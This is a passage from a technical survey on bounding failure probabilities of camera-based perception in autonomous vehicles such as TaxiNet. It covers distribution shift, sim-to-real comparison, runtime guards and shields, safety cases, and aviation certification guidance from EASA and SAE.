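When engineers don't know what will change, they can assume a limit on the size of the change and take the worst case within it. If the probability of any event in a run differs by at most $\rho$ between testing and operation, a failure probability of at most $\beta$ in testing becomes at most $\beta+\rho$ in operation. With $\beta = 5\%$ and $\rho = 2\%$, the vehicle is safe in at least 93% of runs. But the same $\rho$ would raise a bound of one in a million to about 2%. For rare failures, a limit on the ratio of the probabilities is more useful. If no kind of run becomes more than twice as common, the probability of failure at most doubles.

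Such a limit can also apply to the size of errors. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses one to handle the shift that occurs when engineers change a controller after calibrating an error margin. The method assumes a known limit on how much a run's score can rise when a different controller starts from the same state, and adds an offset to the old margin to cover that rise. The same idea could work for a change in surroundings. In the lane example, a car that can tolerate errors of up to 1.5 m and has a calibrated margin of 1.2 m could withstand any change that adds at most 0.3 m to the largest error in a run.

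The limit is hard to justify. A few hundred new images can't show that two distributions of images differ by less than 1%, and testing whether one particular error has become more common takes about as many images as measuring its rate again. A physical argument can sometimes justify a limit, for example when a small change in camera height shifts the estimated position by a known amount, but nobody has such an argument for dirt on the lens.

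### From simulator to camera

Much of the evidence in this field comes from simulators, so the first environment shift for a real vehicle is from rendered images to photographs. Images produced by a generative network have the same problem. Ma, Wu and colleagues use such a network in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* to link the vehicle's state to its images, and they combine reachability analysis with statistical bounds that assume no particular distribution.

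Matched pairs of real and simulated images make the gap between the two measurable. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses KITTI, a collection of real driving recordings, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates some of them in a simulator. The simulated camera follows the original path frame by frame, so both images in a pair have the same viewpoint. The study tests three networks without retraining them. One estimates the steering angle, another marks the drivable area, and the third marks lane lines.

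Similar outputs on a rendered image and its paired photograph do not prove that the simulator is a good substitute. A network might find the lane from painted lines in the rendered image and from the kerb in the photograph, then fail on a real road without a kerb. *C-DFF* (2026) therefore compares which parts of the scene, such as road or vegetation, determine the output in each image. On the KITTI pairs, it found differences that it describes as useful for debugging simulators. The method is a diagnostic tool and doesn't bound the error rate on real images.

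Pairs of real and simulated images can also make the estimate of the real error rate more precise. Engineers measure the error rate on a very large number of simulated images, then add the average difference in error (real minus simulated) across the pairs. Suppose the network is wrong 30% of the time, and in 2% of pairs it is wrong on exactly one image. With 500 pairs, the margin of error on the real error rate is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 4 points from the 500 photographs alone.

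This advantage disappears for rare errors. If the network makes no errors on the 500 pairs, the bound on the extra errors in real images is 0.6% at 95% confidence, the same bound that the photographs alone give for all errors. A simulator can help engineers find failures and compare designs, but it can't replace the thousands of real images needed to show that an error is rare.

### When a check fails

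A weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate would fail two or three times a year even with nothing wrong, so engineers should set the threshold in advance and retest with fresh data after a failure. Until they have retested, they shouldn't use the old bound for the affected conditions, and the vehicle can keep operating only where the bound still applies.

If the errors turn out to persist, collecting more images of each state won't help, because the rates in the table may already be correct. The engineers need to add the cause to the model or switch to a bound based on whole runs, which requires more runs.

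If the surroundings have changed, for example because it has snowed, engineers should put the new images in a separate table, since pooling them with the old ones would hide the change. They can then rerun the model checker with it. If the change is purely visual, they can keep the equations for the controller and dynamics. But snow on the taxiway also affects grip, so they would have to measure the aircraft's movement again.

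The new calculation may show that the vehicle is not safe enough in snow. The engineers can retrain the network, but they then have to run it on held-out images from every condition, including those that had passed, because the existing tables describe the old network. Excluding snow from the operational design domain takes less work, provided that a person or system can tell when it is snowing.

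## Rejecting doubtful estimates and blocking unsafe actions

Logged data can show that a bound no longer holds, but only after the vehicle has relied on it. To add protection during the run, engineers can use a *guard*, which rejects estimates that look doubtful, and a *shield*, which blocks control actions that could be unsafe.

To include this protection in the guarantee, engineers have to add it to the model and recalculate. A guard changes the perception table, because only accepted estimates reach the controller, while a shield limits what the controller can do. Besides staying safe or failing, the vehicle may now stop because the guard accepts no estimate or the shield permits no action. The chance of failure means little without the chance of stopping, since a guard that rejected every image would prevent every steering error by stopping the vehicle.

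### A guard for TaxiNet

Păsăreanu and colleagues built a guard from the values that neurons, the units of TaxiNet's network, compute on the way to its estimate. They used a tool called Prophecy to learn a decision tree from 5,554 images. The tree captures patterns in 160 neurons near the end of the network that are associated with large errors, defined as more than 1 m in position or 5 degrees in heading.

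Each path through the tree gives a rule. One rule sets limits on the values of seven neurons, and the network made a large error on all 755 images that matched it. The guard keeps only the rules that matched many images and rejects any new image that matches one of them. The network already computes these values, so the check takes almost no extra time.

On the separate set of 11,108 images, the guard accepted 9,125, or 82.1%:

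| | All images | Accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Position correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading correct | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Average position error | 1.19 m | 1.07 m |
| Average heading error | 7.9 degrees | 6.4 degrees |

The guard rejected 34% of the images with a wrong heading and 11% of those with a correct one, so two-thirds of the wrong headings still reached the controller. For an aircraft just to the right of the centreline, position accuracy fell from 65.8% to 62.8%. The network had the position right in 353 of the 407 images of that state that the guard rejected, although its heading estimate may have been poor.

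The guard does more for steering than for accuracy, and steering matters more. It lowers the chance of mistaking a right heading for a left one, which is one of the errors in the most dangerous two-step sequence, from 10.7% to 4.8%. With the table for accepted images, the chance of exceeding the heading limit within two steps falls from 0.98% to about 0.43%.

### After a rejection

In the model, the aircraft takes another picture after each rejection and aborts after ten rejections in a row. The chance of aborting at a given step is therefore

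$$(1-0.821)^{10} \approx 3.4\times10^{-8}$$

or about one in 30 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take the very small chance of aborting as a sign that the mechanism works well.

But the calculation treats every new picture as an independent draw. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes ten in a third of a second, during which an aircraft at 5 m/s moves less than 2 m. A shadow that caused the first rejection will probably still be there for the tenth. If each rejection has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of aborting is $0.179\times0.9^9$, or 6.9%, about two million times the model's figure.

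Because some pictures are nearly identical, the 76% heading accuracy for accepted images may also be too high for those accepted right after a rejection. That figure is an average over all accepted images, most of which didn't follow a rejection. A picture accepted after several rejections may differ only slightly from the rejected ones, and the network got the heading right in just 42% of rejected pictures. Engineers can check this in logged runs by calculating accuracy separately for estimates accepted straight after a rejection. The same logs would show how often one rejection is followed by another.

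The model makes two other simplifications. It uses one acceptance rate for every state, although the guard accepted 95% of images with the aircraft pointing left and only 79% with it pointing straight. It also holds the aircraft still until the guard accepts an image, while a real aircraft would keep rolling.

### Monitoring the conditions

A guard can also monitor the surroundings instead of the network's neurons. NASA's work on centreline tracking provides a basis for this. Its statistical analysis tool, SYSAI, fits a model to simulated runs and uses it to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe settings. Because brightness and contrast interact, as He and colleagues found, separate limits on each would either reject some safe combinations or accept some unsafe ones.

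A monitor can measure both quantities during a run and hand over control before they reach the boundary. It needs a margin because the boundary is an estimate. It protects only against the conditions it measures, so a monitor for brightness and contrast would probably miss a speck of dirt on the lens.

### Blocking actions with conformal sets

A shield starts from what would be safe if the vehicle knew its true state. For each state $s$ and action $a$, a model checker calculates the lowest achievable risk after taking that action:

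$$\sigma(s,a)=\min_{\text{later actions}}\Pr(\text{unsafe within } n \text{ steps after taking } a \text{ in } s)$$

The shield permits the action if this risk is at most a chosen limit $\lambda$.

A real vehicle has only an estimate of its state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to turn this estimate into a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Its shield permits an action only if the action is safe in every state in the set.

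Suppose the set for a TaxiNet image contains "centre, straight" and "far left, pointing left". Turning right is safe in both cases, so the shield permits it. If the set instead contains "far left, pointing left" and "far right, pointing right", the aircraft must turn right in the first case and left in the second, so no action is safe in both and the aircraft is *stuck*.

Scarbro and colleagues prove a global guarantee for vehicles that know their true state. If such a vehicle starts safe, never gets stuck and always takes a permitted action, its chance of becoming unsafe within $H$ steps is at most

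$$1-(1-\lambda)^{H}$$

With $\lambda = 10\%$, the bound after 30 steps is 96%, which is almost useless. Lowering it to 5% requires a $\lambda$ of about 0.17%. Looking further ahead when building the shield doesn't improve the bound, because $n$ doesn't appear in it.

This theorem does not cover the conformal shield. Scarbro and colleagues aim instead for a weaker, local guarantee that each permitted action, with 95% probability, leaves the vehicle able to keep its later risk below $\lambda$ if it perceives everything perfectly from then on. They have not proved this guarantee. It would follow if the calibration images came from the states that the shielded vehicle visits, but the shield changes where the vehicle goes. They suggest collecting new images with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but leave the proof to future work.

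They tested the shield on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for the taxiing aircraft. They collected 5,500 images by placing the robot at random points on a taxiway, used 15% of them for calibration, and used a model checker to compute the outcome of runs of up to 30 steps. They compared the conformal shield with a simpler one that relies on the network's single best estimate. With 95% sets, the conformal shield failed less often and completed more runs. With 99% and 99.5% sets, failures were even rarer, but the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the simpler shield.

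### Using the history of estimates

The conformal shield uses only the latest image. If an aircraft was near the centreline a moment ago, it can't now be at the far edge of the taxiway, so a shield that also uses past estimates can rule out some states. Scarbro and Mangal do this with a *belief*, a probability for each possible state given all past estimates and actions. After each step, their shield updates the belief using the dynamics and the perception table.

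The table's entries are intervals, so many beliefs are consistent with the same history. Suppose a vehicle that isn't moving is in state 1 with a probability $b$ between 40% and 60%, and otherwise in state 2. The network now gives an estimate that it produces with probability $w_1$, between 70% and 90%, in state 1 and with probability $w_2$, between 20% and 40%, in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is

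$$b'=\frac{b\,w_1}{b\,w_1+(1-b)\,w_2}$$

The lowest value is $0.28/(0.28+0.24) = 54\%$, and the highest is $0.54/(0.54+0.08) = 87\%$. A shield that requires at least 50% certainty permits an action that is safe only in state 1, while one that requires 60% blocks it.

With many states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute. Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a simpler, larger set, which they find by linear programming. With the larger set, the shield may block a safe action, but it never permits an action that it would block with the exact set.

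Their theorem has the same nested form as the guarantees in earlier sections. Let $c$ be the certainty the shield requires, and let $g$ be the lowest chance that an action that is safe for the true state keeps the vehicle safe for one more step. Then

$$\Pr_{\text{test data}}\Big[\ \Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (c\,g)^H\ \Big]\ge 1-\alpha$$

The theorem requires an exact model of the dynamics and a safe starting state. Unlike the conformal shield's calibration, the perception table stays valid when the shield changes how often the vehicle visits each state.

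The bound is loose. In all four case studies $g$ is 1, so with a required certainty of 95%, the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure over 20 steps of TaxiNet is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. In the tests, 66% of such runs avoided failure. Raising the guarantee to 99% would take a required certainty of 99.95%, and the shield would then probably block almost every action.

Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with a simpler one that tracks a single belief based on the measured fractions, and with one that uses only the latest estimate. A trained controller proposed each action, and if the shield blocked it, the vehicle took a random permitted action instead. The table gives the results at each shield's lowest failure rate, when the researchers drew the true error rates at random from within the intervals:

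| Case study | All consistent beliefs | Single belief | Latest estimate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 25.5% failed, 21.5% stuck | 35.5% failed, 15.5% stuck | 8.5% failed, 91.5% stuck |
| Obstacle | 6% failed, 80% stuck | 16% failed, 52% stuck | 1–2% failed, 98–99% stuck |

In the Obstacle case study, a robot must avoid obstacles on a grid, but its 50 states produce only three different observations. Using the full set of beliefs lowered the failure rate in both case studies, but in Obstacle it also lowered the share of completed runs from 32% to 14%. The failure rates are probably a little too low, because each is the best result from nine settings with 200 runs each.

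The full method was too slow for the other two case studies, CartPole and Refuel. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, a single observation nearly identifies the state, and all the shields that could run completed 97–99% of runs without getting stuck. In Refuel, a robot must avoid obstacles without running out of fuel, and its observations show neither danger directly. A faster version of the method that samples beliefs prevented every failure in Refuel, but only by getting stuck in every run. The shield that used only the latest estimate completed about 97% of Refuel runs when set to require little certainty.

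Scarbro and Mangal also ran their shields on the perception data from the conformal study. At its lowest failure rate, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5%, and completed 2%. The shield with all consistent beliefs failed in 32%, got stuck in 46%, and completed 22%. When the researchers chose settings to maximize completed runs, the conformal shield completed 25% and the single-belief shield 38%.

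Using the history is less reliable when errors persist, because the belief update treats each estimate as independent evidence even if a shadow makes the network repeat the same mistake. TaxiNet's network gives the position as "centre" 84.2% of the time when the aircraft is centred and 33.9% of the time when it is just to the right. If both positions start out equally likely and the aircraft stays where it is, one "centre" estimate raises the probability of being centred to 71%, and three raise it to 94%. If the second and third estimates only repeat the first because of a shadow, the correct figure is still 71%, and a shield that requires 90% certainty would permit actions that it should block.

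### Correcting the estimate

Engineers can also give the controller a more cautious estimate instead of blocking an action. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* does this by reversing a perception contract, with a second network that learns which true states could have produced a given estimate. The system then passes the riskiest of those states to the controller. If the estimate from a car's camera is that the vehicle ahead is 30 m away, but the true distance could be anything from 22 to 35 m, the controller acts as if it were 22 m.

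The study tests this in simulation on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. Three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather give 54 scenarios. When given true positions, the car was safe in all of them. With the original perception networks, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened the drives by an average of 2.8%.

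The proof of safety assumes that the set of possible states always contains the true state. On test data, the set contained it for 91.2% of estimates, and according to the study, all 12 remaining failures resulted from sets that missed it. At that rate, if misses were independent, the assumption would hold for ten estimates in a row only about 40% of the time.

The proof also needs states to be ranked by risk, so that any action that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. This ranking makes sense for the distance to the vehicle ahead, because braking that is safe when the vehicle is near is also safe when it is distant. It works less well for lane position. Steering sharply left is safe for a car at the right-hand edge of its lane but could take a car near the left-hand edge out of the lane, even if that car is slightly closer to the middle.

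### Widening the margin in unfamiliar surroundings

A fixed error margin may be too small when the network meets something unlike its training data. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, let the margin grow with a score $u$ that measures how unfamiliar the sensor reading is. On calibration data, they find the largest ratio of error to score, and they multiply each new score by that ratio:

$$\text{margin}=u_{\text{new}}\times\max_i\frac{\text{error}_i}{u_i}$$

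The full method calculates a ratio for each part of the state and combines the results. If the largest ratio is 0.1 m per unit of score, a reading with a score of 15 gets a margin of 1.5 m. A safety filter then changes the controller's command only as much as needed to keep the vehicle safe despite errors within the margin.

Yun and Azizan tried two scores. One comes from an ensemble of several networks and measures how much their estimates disagree. The other, called SCOD, needs only one network and compares its sensitivity to the new input with its sensitivity to the training data. In the main test, a simulated model car used laser distance readings to steer around an obstacle. The researchers had trained its network on small round obstacles, then tested it on much larger squares, triangles and stars, with 1,000 runs for each filter:

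| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin from the ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

They also tested a simulated four-legged robot with a camera. In fog-like conditions, the robot collided in 97 of 100 runs without a margin and in no runs with either version of the method.

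These results are impressive, but the margin only partly explains them. With SCOD, the margin covered the actual distance error only 20.6% of the time. The comparison also lacks a filter with a large fixed margin, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from adapting the margin. Before calculating the ratio, Yun and Azizan remove calibration cases with unusual scores, because a very low score with an ordinary error would make the ratio huge. But in those low-score cases, the network was wrong and the score gave no warning. When the researchers kept nearly all of the cases with unusual scores, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%.

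None of the methods in this section has an unconditional proof for surroundings unlike those in the calibration data. The interval shield comes closest, because its theorem still holds in new surroundings if every error rate stays within its original interval. The proof for corrected estimates holds wherever the set contains the true state. ATOM-CBF depends on its uncertainty score rising whenever the network is badly wrong, which nobody has proved, and the TaxiNet guard depends on rules that worked on earlier images.

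### The cost of stopping

Most of these methods reduce failures partly by stopping the vehicle more often. If a stop leads to harm with probability $r$, the total risk is

$$\Pr(\text{harm})=\Pr(\text{failure})+r\,\Pr(\text{stop})$$

For TaxiNet, the shield that uses only the latest estimate has a total risk of $8.5\%+91.5\%\,r$, while the shield that uses all consistent beliefs has a total risk of $25.5\%+21.5\%\,r$. The two are equal when $r$ is about 24%. Below that, the latest-estimate shield is safer, but it blocks nearly everything and no run would reach its end.

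Even a low false-alarm rate can produce an alarm on most trips. Suppose a guard checks ten images a second and wrongly raises an alarm on one in a thousand. Over a five-minute taxi, it would check 3,000 images and raise three false alarms on average. If the alarms were independent, 95% of taxis would have at least one. Pilots may start to ignore alarms that occur this often. Requiring several rejections in a row removes brief false alarms but delays the response to real ones. During a three-second delay, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s and pointing 10 degrees off the centreline moves 2.6 m sideways.

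The danger of stopping depends on the location. A robot can usually halt safely in an empty room, but an aircraft that halts on an active taxiway blocks the traffic behind it. TaxiNet's errors are common where another runway crosses the aircraft's path, so a guard that detected those errors well would tend to stop the aircraft there, in the way of crossing traffic. An aircraft about to land can't stop and has to climb away and try again.

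The fallback must also work when the camera fails. A backup controller that uses the same images would fail for the same reasons, so the vehicle needs a pilot or an independent source of position, such as satellite navigation. Engineers can model the fallback as another controller with its own error rates and reaction time. They can then calculate whether it is safe from every state in which the guard or shield might activate it, including those where the vehicle is already close to the edge.

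## Turning the bound into a certification argument

A regulator who receives a bound on the chance of failure has to decide whether to believe it and whether it is good enough. Engineers address both questions in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for every claim. For a vehicle that steers by camera, the argument rests on six claims:

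| Claim | Evidence | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The list covers the operating conditions | Records of weather, light and routes, compared with the list | A condition nobody listed, such as the aircraft's own shadow |
| The test data are valid | An audit of labels, sampling and access to the test images | Counting neighbouring frames as independent, or reusing the test set |
| The error bounds are correct | Counts for every state, with $\alpha$ shared among all the intervals | Entering zero for errors that never occurred |
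| The closed-loop model is conservative | Whole test runs and a check for persistent errors | A lasting cause of errors, or states that are too coarse |
| The environment has not changed | Fresh labelled images from operation | Snow, worn paint or a new camera |
| The protection works | Tests of the guard and fallback on images the network gets wrong | A guard or backup that fails for the same reasons as the network |

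Engineers can easily spoil a test set by reusing it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warns in its machine learning guidance that engineers who change the data or the training after seeing test results may need a new, independent test set. Suppose ten versions of a network all miss the requirement, but each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. The engineers would submit a version that passed, and the chance that at least one does could be as high as 50%.

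Engineers account for doubt about the six claims in different ways, depending on its source. If one taxi in 10,000 takes place in a condition missing from the list, they can count all such taxis as failures and add 1 in 10,000 to $\beta$, the chance of failure. Doubt from a limited sample belongs in $\alpha$. The claim that the closed-loop model is conservative rests on judgement, so the safety case has to state it as an assumption.

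### A budget with two totals

Suppose the target is that at most one taxi in 1,000 ends with the aircraft off the taxiway or in a collision, at 95% confidence. The figures in this budget are invented:

| What could go wrong | Highest chance per taxi | Share of $\alpha$ | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft fails in a listed condition | 0.04% | 3% | Error tables and the closed-loop calculation |
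| The taxi takes place in an unlisted condition, which counts as a failure | 0.01% | 1% | 46,000 logged taxis, none in an unlisted condition |
| The guard stops the aircraft and the stop causes an accident | 0.01% | 1% | 400 stops in the logged taxis, and 530 staged stops without an accident |
| Total | 0.06% | 5% | |

The bound on the last risk combines two others, each with half of the 1% share of $\alpha$. The guard stops at most 1% of taxis, and at most 1% of stops cause an accident.

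To allow for changed surroundings, the engineers assume that no kind of taxi becomes more than one and a half times as common as in their data. This raises the upper bound on the share of unsafe taxis from 0.06% to 0.09%. They can then claim with 95% confidence that at least 99.91% of taxis are safe, provided that the data are valid, the closed-loop model is conservative and the surroundings change no more than assumed.

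A pilot steered the logged taxis while the guard ran in the background. Closed-loop shift could make the guard stop the aircraft more often when the network steers, so the 1% stop rate also depends on the assumption that this shift does not raise it.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that the closed-loop model is not conservative. If the model is not conservative, the calculation puts no limit on the failure rate, so the reviewer's estimate of the risk on the next taxi could be about 2%, more than twenty times the 0.09% in the claim. A second line of evidence that doesn't use the model can reduce this estimate. For example, 3,000 simulated taxis without a failure would bound the failure rate at 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If that bound holds, a 2% chance that the model is wrong adds only 0.002% to the risk.

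### What the targets require

In aviation, the permitted failure rate depends on the harm a failure could do. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes the usual procedure for a learned function. Engineers list the ways the function could fail and rate the severity of each. The severity determines a maximum probability of failure and a *development assurance level* (DAL), which sets how rigorous the development process must be.

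For large aeroplanes, the customary targets are averages per flight hour. The last column gives the number of failure-free hours needed to support each target at 95% confidence by testing alone, which is about 3 divided by the target rate:

| Severity | Typical effect | Target rate per hour | DAL | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 |
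| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 3 billion |

The same arithmetic applies to any independent trials, so 300,000 taxi operations without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 per operation. If one failure occurs, the same claim requires about 474,000 operations.

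Engineers must convert an hourly target to a rate per taxi before comparing it with a bound per taxi. If flights last two hours on average and each includes two taxis, a target of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour allows 2 in 100,000 per flight, or 1 in 100,000 per taxi. The best retrained TaxiNet still left the runway in 0.5% of simulated runs, 500 times that rate, although those runs lasted only 30 seconds and many started well off the centreline.

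The class of a taxiway excursion depends on what lies beside the taxiway. An aircraft that rolls onto flat grass at 5 m/s would probably count as a minor or major failure. If it could hit a fuel truck or enter a runway where another aircraft is landing, the failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. A hazard analysis has to consider realistic severe outcomes, so the same network might have a target of 1 in 100,000 at one airport and a far stricter one at another. Small aircraft have somewhat looser targets for the worst failures. US guidance has allowed about 1 catastrophic failure in 100 million hours for an aircraft of the Cessna Caravan's weight.

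Simulation makes the major target reachable, although the results would apply only to the simulator. He and Schumann report in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* that one simulated trip down the runway takes about three minutes. At that speed, a hundred simulators would complete 300,000 trips in just over six days, but 3 billion would take about 171 years.

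### The case against relying on tests

Computer scientists debated this problem for ordinary software long before neural networks steered aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, argued that no realistic test programme can show a failure rate of 1 in a billion per hour, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Running many copies at once helps, but not nearly enough.

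Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), partly by using Bayesian statistics. Suppose an engineer starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After $T$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without one is

$$\Pr(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

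When $t = T$, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. Testing therefore supports confident predictions only over periods much shorter than the test.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

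Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in the United States, had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Even if nobody had died in any crash involving its cars, this distance would only bound the death rate at about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate in RAND's calculation. Less severe crashes are common enough to measure. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, analyzed 56.7 million of these miles and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had.

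This is strong evidence about injuries, but none of it transfers to aircraft, and a reviewer can infer little from it about the error rate of a particular camera network. Waymo's cars also use radar and laser sensors, which may have compensated for many of the camera's errors. The company also updated its software over those miles, so a bound computed from all of them applies to the current version only if the updates did not make the software less safe.

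### Using other evidence

One reply to Butler and Finelli is that engineers rarely start with no evidence about a system. Suppose proofs and earlier tests persuade them that a system has a 90% chance of never failing, and that otherwise it fails on average once in 1,000 taxi operations. After 5,000 operations without a failure, Bayes' rule reduces the probability that the system can fail from 10% to 0.07%.

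But the result depends on how often a faulty system would fail. If it would fail once in a million taxis, the same 5,000 taxis leave the doubt at almost exactly 10%. Tests quickly rule out high failure rates but barely affect beliefs about low ones, so nearly all the support for a very low rate must come from the earlier evidence. For a neural network this evidence is limited, because nobody can inspect its weights the way they would inspect code.

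Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on how independently the networks fail. If two perception networks each fail dangerously in one taxi in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in one taxi in a million. If the second network also fails in 5% of the taxis where the first one does, the rate of joint failure is 1 in 20,000, 50 times as high.

Independence is hard to establish. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Two networks that process the same camera's image of the same shadow have even more in common. EASA asks applicants to check that items meant to be independent have uncorrelated errors.

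Testing for this can take as much data as redundancy was meant to save. To show at 95% confidence that the second network shares at most one in 1,000 of the first network's failures, engineers need about 3,000 failures of the first network, none of them shared by the second. At one failure per 1,000 taxis, collecting them takes about 3 million taxis, the same number needed to test the pair directly for a failure rate of one in a million. Engineers can find failures faster by searching for difficult conditions, but must then show that these failures resemble the ones that occur in service.

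They can also design the system to depend less on perception. In the design Durand and colleagues describe, the network is a small part of a larger system and does not operate the aircraft's controls directly. Conventional software limits and monitors the network's output.

For TaxiNet, a monitor might use satellite positioning to stop the aircraft before it leaves the taxiway. If the monitor misses at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous deviations, the network can cause such a deviation in 1 taxi in 100 and the combination still meets a target of 1 in 100,000. About 300 taxis without a deviation would support the network's rate, and 3,000 staged deviations that the monitor catches would support the monitor's rate. Testing the whole system directly would take 300,000 taxis. Each rate is supported at 95% confidence, so the combined confidence is 90%. The staged deviations have to resemble the ones the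 network causes, and satellite positioning has to work beside the terminal buildings.

Durand and colleagues also reduce the number of tests needed. Their method, Bayesian safety validation, fits a fast approximate model of where a network fails and uses it to choose the next test conditions. It weights failures by how often each condition is expected to occur in operation, so the targeted search doesn't inflate the estimated failure rate. The search can still miss a small region where the network fails. Durand and colleagues note that EASA considers such an estimate necessary but not sufficient for certification.

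### What EASA asks for

EASA's main published guidance on this is Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, which covers networks trained before deployment and left unchanged afterwards. EASA will initially accept only applications whose learned components do not need development assurance level (DAL) A or B. A taxiing network whose failures could be hazardous or catastrophic is therefore likely to fall outside the guidance unless other parts of the system meet the higher assurance level.

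Statistical bounds enter in two places. Where an applicant has to show quantitatively that a system meets its safety requirements, EASA wants performance metrics to give a *conservative* estimate of the probability of each type of failure. An upper confidence limit fits that description better than a measured fraction. A separate objective asks for a bound on the *generalisation gap*, the difference between the error measured during development, $E_{\text{in}}$, and the expected error in operation, $E_{\text{out}}$:

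$$\Pr_{\text{training data}}\big(|E_{\text{out}}-E_{\text{in}}|<\varepsilon\big)>1-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ has the same role as $\alpha$ in earlier sections. Engineers add the margin $\varepsilon$ to the measured error.

One way to obtain $\varepsilon$ is from the complexity of the network. A classic formula in EASA's guidance uses the *VC dimension* $d$, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit, and the number of training examples $n$:

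$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

With $d = 1{,}000$, which is tiny for a vision network, and 11,108 images, the same number as Boeing's, the margin at 95% confidence is 53 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the amount of training data is unreasonably large. It therefore also allows bounds from a separate test set, which don't depend on complexity. Hoeffding's bound on 11,108 independent test images gives a margin of 1.2 points.

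Both margins concern the average error over single inputs, and EASA tells applicants to take this into account. In EASA's example procedure, applicants first estimate how often the network fails. They then analyse how later processing changes that probability and look for regions of the operating domain where errors are concentrated. Applicants could use the Markov chains and perception contracts from earlier sections for this analysis, although EASA doesn't prescribe either. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further research.

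The rules are still changing. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", where a person may supervise remotely or not be present. TaxiNet would count as advanced automation if it operated without a pilot, but with an attentive pilot it would probably belong in the category below, in which the system acts under human oversight.

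Binding requirements will come later. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025 in NPA 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA says NPA 2025-07 would require test data to accurately represent operating conditions. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators and monitor them in service, and safety-related systems could not keep learning during operation. EASA gives no confidence level or number of test images in the article.

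### The industry standard and the FAA

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Applicants could use it to show that they meet the authorities' rules. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a first issue limited to supervised learning before deployment and to DAL C or below. That level matches EASA's limit for aircraft but is one level higher than EASA's 2024 guidance allows for air traffic management.

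The standard is late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, after which the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for WG-114, the working group responsible, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The slides describe the approach as "performance-based", with performance thresholds and accepted levels of error, but they mention no confidence level. They also treat a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This makes sense for a network that is expected to misread some images if "correct" means that the network meets its thresholds. The statistics then matter, because a network with a true error rate just above the threshold will often pass a small test.

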